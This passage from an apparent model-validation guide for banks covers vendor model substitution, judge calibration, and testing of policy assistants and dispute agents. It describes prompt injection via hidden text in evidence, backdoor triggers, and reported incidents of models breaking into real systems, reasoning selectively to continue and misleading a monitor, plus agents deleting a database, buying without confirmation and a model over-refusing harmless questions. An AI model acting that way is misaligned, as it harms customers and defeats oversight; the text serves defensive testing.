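The theorems depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. AI systems made several advances against such problems in 2026, but none of these advances disproves the assumptions used here.

The lattice assumption came closest to being affected. In November, Anthropic shared a much faster method for attacking certain structured lattices with a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its other findings strengthen the case for them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues rely on problems about arbitrary lattices, which need not have the structure that the new method exploits.

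CIRG also mentions attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The backdoor theorems need only the weaker assumption that no algorithm solves the relevant problems in polynomial time. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. For example, one that takes 2^√n steps needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, when n = 10,000.

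On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). If a backdoor used an affected signature scheme, someone who knew the weakness might be able to forge its trigger. But an attacker could switch to a different scheme, since the theorem needs only some kind of one-way function. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the hard range of the planted clique problem.

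### Changes the vendor does not announce

The model version in the bank's inventory is useful only if the vendor reports it truthfully. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines language-model providers that charge for one model and secretly run another. The substitute may be a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. A provider can use the substitute for only some requests, or switch back to the real model when it recognizes a well-known benchmark. Compression may affect a model's safety or introduce bias even when the provider has no ill intent.

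*KBF* (2026) cites measurement studies that found deceptive claims about models in "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to them. A bank that buys directly from a large developer probably faces less fraud, but the model's answers may still change without notice. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings, such as how randomly the model chooses its words or which default instructions it receives.

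Outsiders can detect some model substitutions. *KBF* tests what a model can recall near the limits of its knowledge and uses the pattern as a fingerprint. Across 16 commercial services from eight model families, it caught all 155 substitutions that made economic sense for a provider, with no false alarms in 16 controls. By the formula above, though, 16 clean controls are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. The 155 substitutions were also not independent tests, because they all involved the same 16 services. The method also needs an official version of the model for comparison. If the vendor is the only source, the bank can compare the model only with answers saved during validation.

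Partial substitution is harder to catch. If a provider sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, a test of 12 queries has a 54% chance of missing the substitute. *API-TAIL* distinguishes partial substitution, which leaves a few odd answers among normal ones, from a change of settings, which tends to shift all the answers a little. In its tests on real responses and artificial mixtures, it detected low rates of substitution with few queries. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may recognize unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model. Test queries should therefore resemble ordinary business queries.

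A credit score is easier to monitor, because the same application should always get the same score. The validator can save 299 applications with their scores and resubmit them every week. Any difference shows that something has changed, though the change may be in the applicant's credit file if the vendor retrieves a new copy each time. If all 299 scores match, the validator can say with 95% confidence that any change affects less than 1% of similar applications.

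### What a bank can ask for instead

When a vendor will not let a bank inspect its model, the bank can seek other evidence or reduce how much it needs. With either option, someone has a stake in the result.

| Substitute | What it establishes | Who has an interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | That earlier tests still apply, if the vendor keeps its promise | The vendor, which saves money by retiring old versions |
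| Notice of changes | That the bank has time to retest | The vendor, which prefers to call changes minor |
| Right to test | How the model behaved on the inputs tried | The lending managers, who want a pass, and the vendor |
| Evidence from the vendor | What the vendor is willing to put in writing | The vendor, which chooses what to show |
| Outside assurance report | What an assessor found, for one version and a stated scope | Whoever paid, and an assessor who wants repeat business |
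| Limits on use | The most the bank can lose through the restricted use | The lending managers, who lose business |
| Refusal to buy | Nothing about the model, though the bank avoids its risk | Validators, whom few people blame for a model the bank never used |

A contract for a fixed version might require the vendor to keep the validated model available for twelve months. For a language model, the contract should also fix the settings and default instructions, because these can change while the version name stays the same. The bank can use the weekly resubmission of saved applications to check that the vendor is keeping to the contract.

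Notice of model changes works best when the contract defines a change by its effects. For example, it could require the vendor to give 60 days' notice of any update that moves more than 1% of an agreed set of scores by more than one percentage point. The vendor should keep both versions available during those 60 days so the validator can run them on the same applications. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice as soon as possible afterward.

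The right to test should cover enough queries to produce useful bounds, which may mean 299 for each important customer group. The bank should be able to send test queries through its ordinary account, where the vendor cannot easily single them out, and to show the results to its examiners.

Many vendors supply no evidence of independent validation. A bank is more likely to get evidence if it asks for specific facts before it signs, such as the dates of the training data, the kinds of borrower the data cover, results by group and known failures. If the vendor puts a false answer in the contract, the bank may be able to claim damages, but only after the loss. The bank can get more reliable evidence by asking the vendor to score past applications whose outcomes only the bank knows, because the vendor cannot choose which results to show.

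An outside assessor can sometimes get access that the vendor refuses to its customers. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to protect trade secrets, including software that runs tests without releasing the weights, secure rooms and legal agreements. They also argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. The validator should therefore check which version the assessor examined, what the assessor could see, who chose the test cases and who paid. Even a thorough report on the vendor's data security is not evidence that the score predicts default.

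Several banks could jointly choose and pay for an assessor, which would reduce the vendor's influence. ProSight considers external and shared validation defensible when the validators have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners and developers. Authority is harder to secure, because an assessor can rarely force a vendor to change its product, though a group of large customers might be able to. Each bank would still have to test the score on its own borrowers.

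Limits on use help even when the other evidence is wrong. Suppose a bank runs 2,000 applications a month through the vendor's model, and each failure costs it $500 on average. After 59 clean tests, the bank cannot rule out a 5% failure rate, which would mean 100 failures and a $50,000 loss each month. If the bank is willing to lose only $10,000 a month, it can run 240 more tests, which would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1% if they are all clean, or it can send only 400 applications a month to the model and handle the rest another way.

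This calculation assumes that failures are accidental. To guard against a backdoor, the bank can keep its old fifteen-weight regression running alongside the vendor's score and send large disagreements to a loan officer. If an applicant has bought the secret digits, the vendor's score might show a 2% risk while the regression shows 40%, because the backdoor doesn't affect the bank's own model. Disagreements that don't involve a backdoor will take up some of the officers' time, and a borderline applicant who bought the digits may still be approved.

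Refusing a model is most useful before the bank signs, when the vendor still wants the sale and the bank does not yet depend on the model. The validator can make refusal a realistic option by estimating how much money the bank would give up, as in the earlier comparison between the additive model and the 1,000 trees. If the vendor's score would save the bank $144,000 a year in defaults but the fee is $150,000, the bank has no financial reason to accept a model it cannot inspect.

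## Testing generative AI applications

The bank's next project is an assistant that answers employees' questions from its policy documents. A branch employee types "second late fee waiver ok?" and the assistant replies that a branch manager may approve a second waiver of up to $50, with a link to the fee policy. The language model comes from a vendor, so the validator again has only black-box access to it. But the bank can inspect and change most of what surrounds the model.

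When a question arrives, a search component looks through several thousand short passages cut from the policy documents and picks the five that seem most relevant. The application builds a prompt from these passages, the question and standing instructions such as "answer only from these passages". The model writes an answer, and a filter may block it, for instance if it contains a customer's account number. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation.

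### What to validate

Banks disagree about whether to validate generative AI tools. Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that most banks skipped validation for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and similar applications by classifying them as productivity tools. At least two, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, were validating such applications by default before the 2011 guidance ended. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model like the one behind Copilot. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, agrees that this is difficult but wants banks to validate both the generative AI system and the applications built on it before deployment.

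Nobody can test everything a general-purpose model might write, but the bank's policy assistant has one job, and a validator can check how well it does that job. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) recommends testing the whole configuration as employees will use it: the model and its settings, the prompt, the search component, the filters and any human review. The bank keeps all of these fixed during the test, and a later change to any of them is a reason to test again.

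Parts of an application outside the language model can make a large difference to its performance. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk system that looks up passages in a lending policy. For each of 28 questions, its developers scored the search 1 if the right section came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Keyword search averaged 0.818, and search by meaning averaged 0.964. A bank could switch search methods without changing the language model.

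Public benchmarks test only the model. They contain no questions about this bank's fee policy, and they usually run the model without the bank's documents, instructions or filters. Ali and colleagues cite a study in which a model's rank on public leaderboards poorly predicted its performance on routine business tasks. The bank can use benchmarks to choose which models to try, but it still has to test the finished assistant.

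Older validation concepts still help organize the testing of generative AI applications. For example, *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) treats prompt design as part of conceptual soundness and false statements as part of outcomes analysis.

### Questions and reference answers

First, the people who own the policies decide which errors would do harm. If the assistant wrongly tells an employee that no approval is needed to release a payment held for a fraud check, the customer could lose the money. If it gives the right rule but links to the wrong page, the employee spends an extra minute finding the right one. An unnecessary "I don't know" is usually tolerable because the employee can call the policy team, but too many make the assistant useless.

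Test questions should come from real employees, for instance from a small trial or the policy team's old emails. Language models can write questions cheaply, but those questions may not resemble what people type. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) found that questions a model generated in a single step averaged about 20 words, compared with 10 for real users' questions. The paper's more elaborate method, which imitated real users' style, produced questions of about 9 words. Once an assistant is in use, its logs are the best source, but WatersTechnology reported that a third of banks keep none for their generative AI.

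A random sample contains too few dangerous questions. If 2% of questions concern fraud holds, a sample of 300 will contain about six. The validator can add 60 more and report their results separately, or give them less weight when calculating the overall error rate. The sample also needs questions whose answers are not in the documents. Katerenchuk and colleagues included some in their test of 258 questions from three financial institutions. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 20.2% of the questions, the untuned model they started from declined 4.3%, and their own product declined 12.0%. They consider GPT-4.1's rate too cautious and the untuned model's rate unsafe. But an overall refusal rate does not show whether the assistant declined the right questions, so a validator should count refusals separately for answerable and unanswerable ones.

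Two policy experts then write a reference answer for each question, listing the facts that a correct answer must contain and the passage that supports them. For the fee question, these facts are the manager's approval and the $50 limit. Even careful test designers make mistakes at this step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark, and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. So when the assistant's answer differs from the reference answer, someone should check the policy before recording an error. As with a vendor's model, the validator should keep the final test questions secret from the developers.

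### Testing search and answering separately

A wrong answer can come from a search that missed the right passage or from a model that misread it. The validator can separate these causes by recording, for each question, whether the right passage was among the five that the search component picked. The results for 300 answerable questions might look like this:

| | Right passage found | Right passage missed |
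|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 256 | 6 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 14 |
| **Total** | **270** | **30** |

The search component missed the right passage for only a tenth of the questions, but those questions produced 14 of the 24 wrong answers. Better search would probably help more than a better model, but it would not fix the other ten errors. The validator can study those by giving the model the right passage by hand and checking its answers.

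The six correct answers without the right passage offer limited reassurance, because the model probably relied on general knowledge of banking and would give the same answers after the bank changed its policy. *LakeQuest* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated retail-bank tasks, found that a model with no access to the bank's data still answered 88% of the financial planner's questions correctly. The validator can run the assistant with its search component switched off to find questions that do not test document use.

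*LakeQuest* also shows that a good search score does not guarantee accurate answers. The system it tested found at least 85% of the relevant policies for seven of nine job roles, but its final answers were often much less accurate because it had trouble applying the rules to individual account records.

Search scores can also overstate how well a system performs. In the *CredWise* test, the right section was among the top five keyword results for all 28 questions. By the zero-failure formula from the previous section, that result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 10%. The policy also had only nine sections, so placing the right one in the top five was not hard.

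### Repeating and rewording the questions

Like the pay-slip reader, the assistant may answer the same question differently on each run. The validator therefore asks every question several times and in several wordings, such as "customer had a late fee refunded in March, can I do it again?"

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy. The 544 questions came in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The paper also calculates how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

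If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only on some tries.

The 86% is not a forecast for the policy assistant. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. But their results do show how a modest difference in accuracy can hide a large difference in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. (Opus also refused to answer some harmless questions, which accounts for 4.4 points of its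 shortfall.)

The pattern of errors suggests what the bank should repair. If the assistant gets the fee question wrong on all five runs, the fee policy may be missing from the search index. If it is wrong on one run in five, two employees who ask the same question on the same day can get different answers and treat their customers differently.

Rewording test questions matters for a similar reason. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the four-question groups with any error had only one wrong answer, so a correct answer to one version was weak evidence that the model would answer the next correctly. Some rewordings should also change the correct answer, for instance by asking about a first waiver instead of a second. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analyzed, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or had accepted a false premise.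 A policy assistant might similarly give the general rule and ignore the exception.

Asking 300 questions in four wordings, five times each, produces 6,000 answers, but the margin of error still depends mainly on the number of distinct questions, as with the altered loan applications in the previous section.

### Setting thresholds before the results

The bank should write down its acceptance thresholds before it sees any results, because people can find reasons why a result they have already seen is good enough. Ali and colleagues suggest two thresholds for each measure. The bank rejects a system that fails the looser one and restricts a system that passes only the looser one. A system must pass the stricter one to go into general use. A system passes a threshold only if the whole margin of error around its result meets the threshold.

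For the assistant, the bank might set the thresholds for wrong answers at 10% and 5%. Harmful errors need a separate, much lower limit, because thousands of correct answers about parking permits do not make up for releasing one fraudulent payment. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers on dangerous topics are harmful, the bank needs to test 299 different questions on those topics and find no harmful answers.

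A global bank piloted Ali and colleagues' method on several tasks, including drafting credit memos, which lenders use to decide on large loans. Graders found that the sources did not support 1.6% of the statements from the better of two models, well under the stricter threshold of 5%. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the bank did not record how many statements were graded, the margin of error or how often graders agreed. One model covered exactly 80% of the required policy points, and the method would have restricted it because the stricter threshold was "more than 80%". Without a margin of error, this narrow miss could easily be due to chance.

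Writing the thresholds down was still useful because it revealed that the "stricter" limit in one pair was looser than the other, and that another project planned to have a model grade its own output.

### AI judges

If an expert needs two minutes to grade each answer, 6,000 answers take 200 hours, which is all the time the earlier staffing estimate allowed for a yearly validation. Many testers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that grades the assistant's answer as good or bad given the question and a reference answer. According to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, almost a third of banks in Risk.net's study have partly automated their generative AI tests, but few use AI judges to approve systems without a person involved.

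AI judges tend to give higher grades to longer answers and to answers from their own model, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect which one wins. A validator can measure each of these biases. To test for length bias, the validator can pad 50 correct answers with harmless repetition and count how many grades change. To test for order bias, the validator can run each comparison in both orders and discard any verdict that changes. Using a judge from a different developer reduces self-preference, although different models can still share errors.

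A product's developers may also have used the judge during training. Katerenchuk and colleagues used the judge JudgeLM to remove poor examples from part of their training data, then to grade the finished model. That model scored 6.21 out of 10, compared with 5.70 for the model they started from, but it did slightly worse on a separate measure that combines correct answers with willingness to answer (0.936 against 0.964). The higher grade may partly reflect training on data that favored the kind of answers JudgeLM scores highly.

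A bank can learn how accurate a judge is on the bank's own questions only by comparing the judge's grades with those of human experts, and the comparison has to include answers that the judge passed. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers that their judge had marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. That check could not detect wrong answers that the judge had marked right, which are usually more dangerous for a bank.

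### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge grades the assistant's answers to 2,000 different questions and flags 10% as bad. Experts then grade a calibration sample of 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and find 40 bad and 160 good. The judge flagged 32 of the 40 bad answers (80%) and passed 152 of the 160 good ones (95%).

If e is the true error rate, the judge flags 80% of the bad answers and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones:

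0.10 = 0.80e + 0.05(1 − e)

Solving for e gives:

e = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 6.7%

So about 133 of the 2,000 answers are bad. The judge caught 107 of them, missed 27 (the numbers are rounded), and wrongly flagged 93 good answers, which means nearly half of its 200 flags were false alarms.

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges, together with a margin of error that takes account of the small calibration sample. The approximate standard error is:

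SE = √[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − e)² s(1 − s)/g + e² c(1 − c)/b ] / (c + s − 1)

Here f is the share of answers flagged (0.10) and n is the number judged (2,000). The judge catches a share c of bad answers (0.80) and passes a share s of good ones (0.95), and the calibration sample contains b bad answers (40) and g good ones (160). The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. That range includes both of the bank's thresholds. When this happens, Ali and colleagues advise collecting more data instead of reaching a verdict.

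Even an unlimited number of judged answers would narrow the range only to between 2.3% and 11.0%, because about four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often the judge wrongly flags good answers. Grading 640 good answers instead of 160 would narrow the range to between 3.7% and 9.6%, which is enough for a restricted launch.

The experts' grades alone might have given a more precise estimate. If the experts had graded 200 answers drawn at random and found the same 6.7% error rate, the margin would have been about 3.5 points either way, compared with 4.7 for the corrected judge. A method called PPI++ combines the experts' grades with the judge's. It starts with the experts' error rate for the random sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's flag rate in that sample differs from its flag rate overall. In this example the margin falls to about 2.8 points, roughly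 what the experts would get by grading 310 answers on their own. Using the judge would therefore have saved them a modest but useful 110 or so gradings.

PPI++ needs a calibration sample that resembles the full set. Lee and colleagues show that the simpler correction works even when the sample has a different share of bad answers from the full set, as this one does, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. The experts still cannot fill the sample with answers the judge has flagged, because that would exaggerate how many of the bad answers the judge catches.

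The simpler correction can also produce a negative error rate, which is impossible. This would happen if the judge flagged only 4% of the assistant's answers, fewer than its usual false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, uses the correction and replaces negative estimates with zero. For the assistant, an estimate of zero would mean that false alarms could explain all the flags, but a few of the flagged answers might still be bad.

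The weaker the judge, the more the correction magnifies errors in the flag rate. The correction divides by c + s − 1, which is 0.75 here, so a one-point error in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1.3 points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured this quantity for two judges on benchmark questions. For one judge grading biology answers, it was 0.38 when a model called Qwen 2.5 had written the answers and only 0.09 when Gemma 3 had. At 0.09, a one-point error moves the estimate by about 11 points. In one comparison, applying the same calibration to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. These models were fairly small, and the quantity may vary less with a stronger judge, but a bank that replaces the model behind its assistant should have experts grade a new sample before it reuses the old correction.

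### When human graders disagree

The correction treats the experts' grades as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that people have already settled any disagreements. But graders can differ widely. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders in computing education used the same scoring guide but showed almost no agreement beyond chance, and were inconsistent when they regraded the same work.

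A few disputed expert grades can substantially change the corrected error rate. In the example, the judge flagged eight answers that the experts called good. If a stricter expert grades four of them as bad, the judge has caught 36 of 44 bad answers and passed 152 of 156 good ones, and the corrected error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.4%. The confidence interval does not include this uncertainty, but the validator can show it by repeating the calculation with each expert's grades.

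Simple agreement rates hide the problem because most answers are good. Say two experts grade the same 200 answers. Both call 150 good and 24 bad, and they disagree on 26, of which one expert calls 12 bad and the other 14. They agree on 87%, but two people who called answers bad equally often at random would agree on about 70%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.87 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.57

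Ali and colleagues require at least 0.6 before a measure can count toward approval. Below that, the bank should rewrite the grading rules and grade again. The experts may be disagreeing about whether an answer that omits the $50 limit is wrong or merely incomplete, which the owner of the fee policy should decide.

### How much testing the assistant needs

A bank with 50 generative AI applications cannot test all of them this thoroughly. In *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a control framework that they call compatible with SR 26-2, the April guidance, although that guidance excludes generative AI.

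The framework has four steps. The bank defines the approved use, then assigns a risk level according to how close the output is to a decision and how much harm it could do. Correcting grammar is low risk, while drafting the reasons for refusing a loan is critical. Next, the bank checks that the source documents are approved, relevant and specific enough for the task. Finally, it tests the outputs and keeps monitoring them. The listed use closest to the assistant's is summarizing credit policy for internal users, which carries moderate risk. Mao and colleagues would check that these summaries are accurate, complete, relevant and free of unsupported statements, and that the citations are accurate if the system retrieves documents.

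Checking the source documents can reveal errors that the other tests miss. If the bank replaced its fee policy in June but left the old version in the search index, the assistant could find the old passage, quote it faithfully, cite it correctly and still give a wrong answer. However, the framework sets no numerical thresholds or sample sizes, so a bank could complete all four steps with very little evidence.

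Ali and colleagues give a more specific scheme. They rate a system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequences of its errors from 1 to 4, then average the two and round up to get its level. An assistant that only answers questions has an autonomy of 0. If its answers only inform an employee's judgment, the consequence rating is 2 and the system is at level 1, which requires grading at least 100 items, such as sentences or answers. If employees act on the answers in ways that change customers' accounts, the consequence rating is 3 and the system is at level 2, which adds confidence intervals, a check of agreement between graders and at least two runs of each question. Four or more runs become compulsory only at level 3. Extra runs take little work once the questions exist, so the bank might reasonably do more than the scheme requires.

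Mao and colleagues would also have a person approve the output in moderate-risk uses. The obvious person to approve a policy assistant's answer is the employee who asked the question, but that employee may not know the policy well enough to notice a mistake. The bank can make mistakes easier to catch by showing the source passage beside every answer and sending questions about fraud holds to the policy team.

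## Testing AI agents that take actions

Suppose the bank builds an agent to handle disputed card payments. A customer complains about a $180 charge for a hotel room canceled in time. The agent looks up the transaction, asks the hotel for evidence, applies the bank's dispute policy, and then either refunds the customer or writes to refuse. When the policy assistant in the previous section gave a wrong answer, an employee read it before anything happened, but this agent can send a wrong refund before any employee sees it.

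The agent can fail even if its language model passes every test of reading and reasoning. If its search tool covers only the last 90 days, it will not find an older charge. If its permissions cover every account, a mix-up can send money to the wrong person. A note it saved to memory last month may affect today's case, and another agent may pass it a wrong amount. The state of the bank's systems also matters, because a refund that was correct on Monday is a duplicate on Tuesday if the hotel returned the money overnight.

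*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's performance depends on how it gets information. Its τ-Banking test simulates a bank's customer service with 97 tasks and about 700 policy documents. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 18% of the tasks with a keyword search tool, 25% when it could explore the documents through a command line, and 40% when testers gave it the right documents. In one task, a customer raises a dispute and then asks for a higher credit limit. The simulated bank rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so an agent fails if it handles the requests in that order.

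### Permissions outside the model

An instruction such as "never refund more than $200" is only text that the model takes into account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a shopping agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Ordinary code in the payment system should enforce the limit by refusing any request that exceeds it, whatever the model writes. For the dispute agent, the code might allow one refund per open dispute, only to the card used for the payment, and up to $200 per case and $20,000 a day.

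A validator can test these limits without the language model. The validator uses the agent's credentials to send the payment system requests that it should refuse, such as a refund of $200.01, a negative amount, a refund on a closed dispute, or a refund to another customer's card. Sending two refunds of the same charge a few milliseconds apart is also worth trying, because both might pass the check before the system records either one. The validator should also list everything else the agent can access with these credentials, because a developer may have given it broad permissions to save time. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposed framework for banks, would require tests at the limits of every value that a high-risk agent can pass to a tool.

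The evidence from these tests is unusually strong because the validator can read the code, which should refuse a $200.01 refund every time. But the code cannot determine whether a $150 refund is deserved. The agent could still pay 133 undeserved refunds of $150 in a day without exceeding its limits, and the validator has to run the agent to find out how likely that is.

### An isolated copy of the bank's systems

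The validator can build realistic test cases from closed disputes whose correct outcome the bank knows. Working in a copy of the bank's systems, where no payment is real, the validator can restore each account to its state on the day of the complaint and have another language model play the customer.

The validator also has to test whether the test environment is isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that models had broken into the systems of real organizations during security exercises. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. An outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

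A bank should therefore try to reach the live payment system, the email server and the internet from inside the test copy before it starts an agent there. It should also give the agent credentials that the live systems reject, so that one mistake is not enough to move real money. The instructions should state which systems the agent may use. None of Anthropic's instructions did this. When Anthropic reran part of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead with the attack much less often.

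In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that favored continuing the task. In the worst case, the model's written reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which would have missed the incident. Testers should judge an agent by its actions and treat its explanations as weak evidence. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But a dispute agent wrongly connected to live systems could do harm without misbehaving, because it would pay real refunds just by doing its job.

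The copy also has to respond as the real systems do. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a test database gave wrong results without an error message. For example, if an agent misspelled a field name, the database ignored the filter and returned every record. The researchers threw out 51 runs. They found one of the faults only by looking for ways the test setup might be protecting the agent, so a validator should try awkward queries by hand before collecting results.

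Simulated customers are another weak point. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a study that compared them with real people in four countries on retail service tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Testing with simulated customers overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Shi and colleagues checked 194 of their own conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could ruin the task. But a simulator can follow its script without error and still be politer and more orderly than an angry cardholder, so the bank should have employees play the customer in some cases.

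### The final state and the actions taken

After each run, the validator compares the copy's database with the correct outcome, which is how Shi and colleagues grade τ-Banking. The validator cannot rely on the agent's closing message alone. In tests of agents on real smart-home equipment, Zhan, Li and colleagues (*SimVerity*, 2026) found that the reported state, the observable effect and the settled outcome sometimes differed within a single run. A refund has similar stages: the agent writes that it has paid, the payment system accepts the request, the money appears on the customer's account, and the card network settles the transaction days later. The bank has to decide when a refund counts as complete, and the copy has to simulate the process up to that stage.

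An agent can reach the correct final state without taking the required steps. In one τ-Banking task, the system reports that a dispute is still under review, and the customer then claims that the bank has approved it. Many agents paid the credit without checking. If the dispute had been approved by then, the final database would have been correct, and only the record of the agent's actions would have revealed the missing check. The validator should therefore search that record for required steps that the agent skipped and for files it had no reason to open. The validator should not require one exact sequence, because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. They also used an AI judge to look for broken rules in a customer-service test, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

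### Tool failures and hostile text

Rabanser and colleagues made agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most of the 15 models they tested performed almost as well as before. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced many models' performance more.

An average like this can hide the one failure that costs money. If the payment system sends a refund but the connection breaks before it can confirm, an agent that tries again pays twice. The validator should break the connection this way at every step that changes something, then check that the accounts show only one refund. If they show two, the developers can fix it outside the model by giving each refund a unique reference and having the payment system reject duplicates.

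People with a stake in the outcome write some of the material the agent reads, and they may deliberately include instructions meant for the agent. A language model receives this material and its own instructions as one stream of text, so it may follow both. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. For example, a hotel's evidence might include a line in white text on a white page saying that the bank has already decided the case in the hotel's favor. The validator tests for this by planting such text wherever an outsider can write, including complaints, attachments, file names and transaction descriptions. The agent's memory needs a separate test, because a sentence it saves today can affect another case next month.

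To measure the effect of the planted text, the validator runs each case several times with it and several times without it, and compares the agent's actions. If 299 independent attacks all fail, the formula for clean test records gives an upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate, but only for attacks like those tried. A fraudster whose first wording fails will try another. The bank should therefore assume that some attack will eventually succeed, and determine what the agent's permissions would let the attacker take.

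### Reliability over many steps and runs

Suppose a dispute takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the case, the chance of success is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

To handle 99% of cases correctly, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make one error in 2,000 steps. Repeated runs multiply in the same way. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, the chance that it succeeds in all of eight independent runs is:

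0.90⁸ ≈ 0.43

Independence means that a failure at one step or in one run does not change the chance of failure in another. In practice, steps are often not independent, for instance when an agent misreads an amount at the start and uses the wrong figure throughout.

The first calculation also ignores self-correction. If the agent corrects half of its errors before they matter, the error rate falls to 0.5% per step and the chance of finishing correctly rises to 90%. If it corrects four fifths of them, the chance is 96%. A validator can measure self-correction by planting an error partway through a case and checking whether the agent finds it. Self-correction helps most before the agent makes a payment, because noticing a mistake afterward does not recover the money.

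An average success rate across many tasks can mislead, even when each task is run repeatedly. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of handling any given dispute correctly, while another always succeeds on nine tenths of disputes and always fails on the rest. Both average 90%, but if each dispute is run eight times, the first agent succeeds all eight times on about 43% of disputes and the second on 90%. The second agent is easier to manage because the bank can send the disputes it always fails to employees, whereas the first might fail on any dispute.

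τ-Banking's results fall between these extremes. The best score for succeeding in all four runs was 13.4%, by a version of GPT-5.2 that succeeded in 24.7% of single runs. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, the four-run score would have been only 0.4%. Failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks, but many of the successes were not repeatable either. Newer models do much better on single runs, and the top score listed by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis is 51.3%.

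Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably. Results varied even though they turned off random word selection where they could. They measure the consistency of outcomes as the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task also scores 1 if the agent always fails, so the measure means little without the success rate.

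### Stopping and reversing

The validator should also stop the agent partway through a task, such as after it sends a refund but before it updates the dispute record. The agent might pay the same refund again when it restarts. Refunds already in the queue might also still go out after the stop. If the agent pays ten refunds a minute averaging $150 each and the stop takes five minutes to work, the bank pays out another $7,500.

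The agent also needs a way to abandon a task. In the incident that Anthropic added in September, the model tried to abort the exercise eight times, had no working way to do so, and broke into outside systems. A dispute agent that finds two contradictory records should be able to hand the case to an employee, and the validator should include some test cases where handing it over is the only correct outcome.

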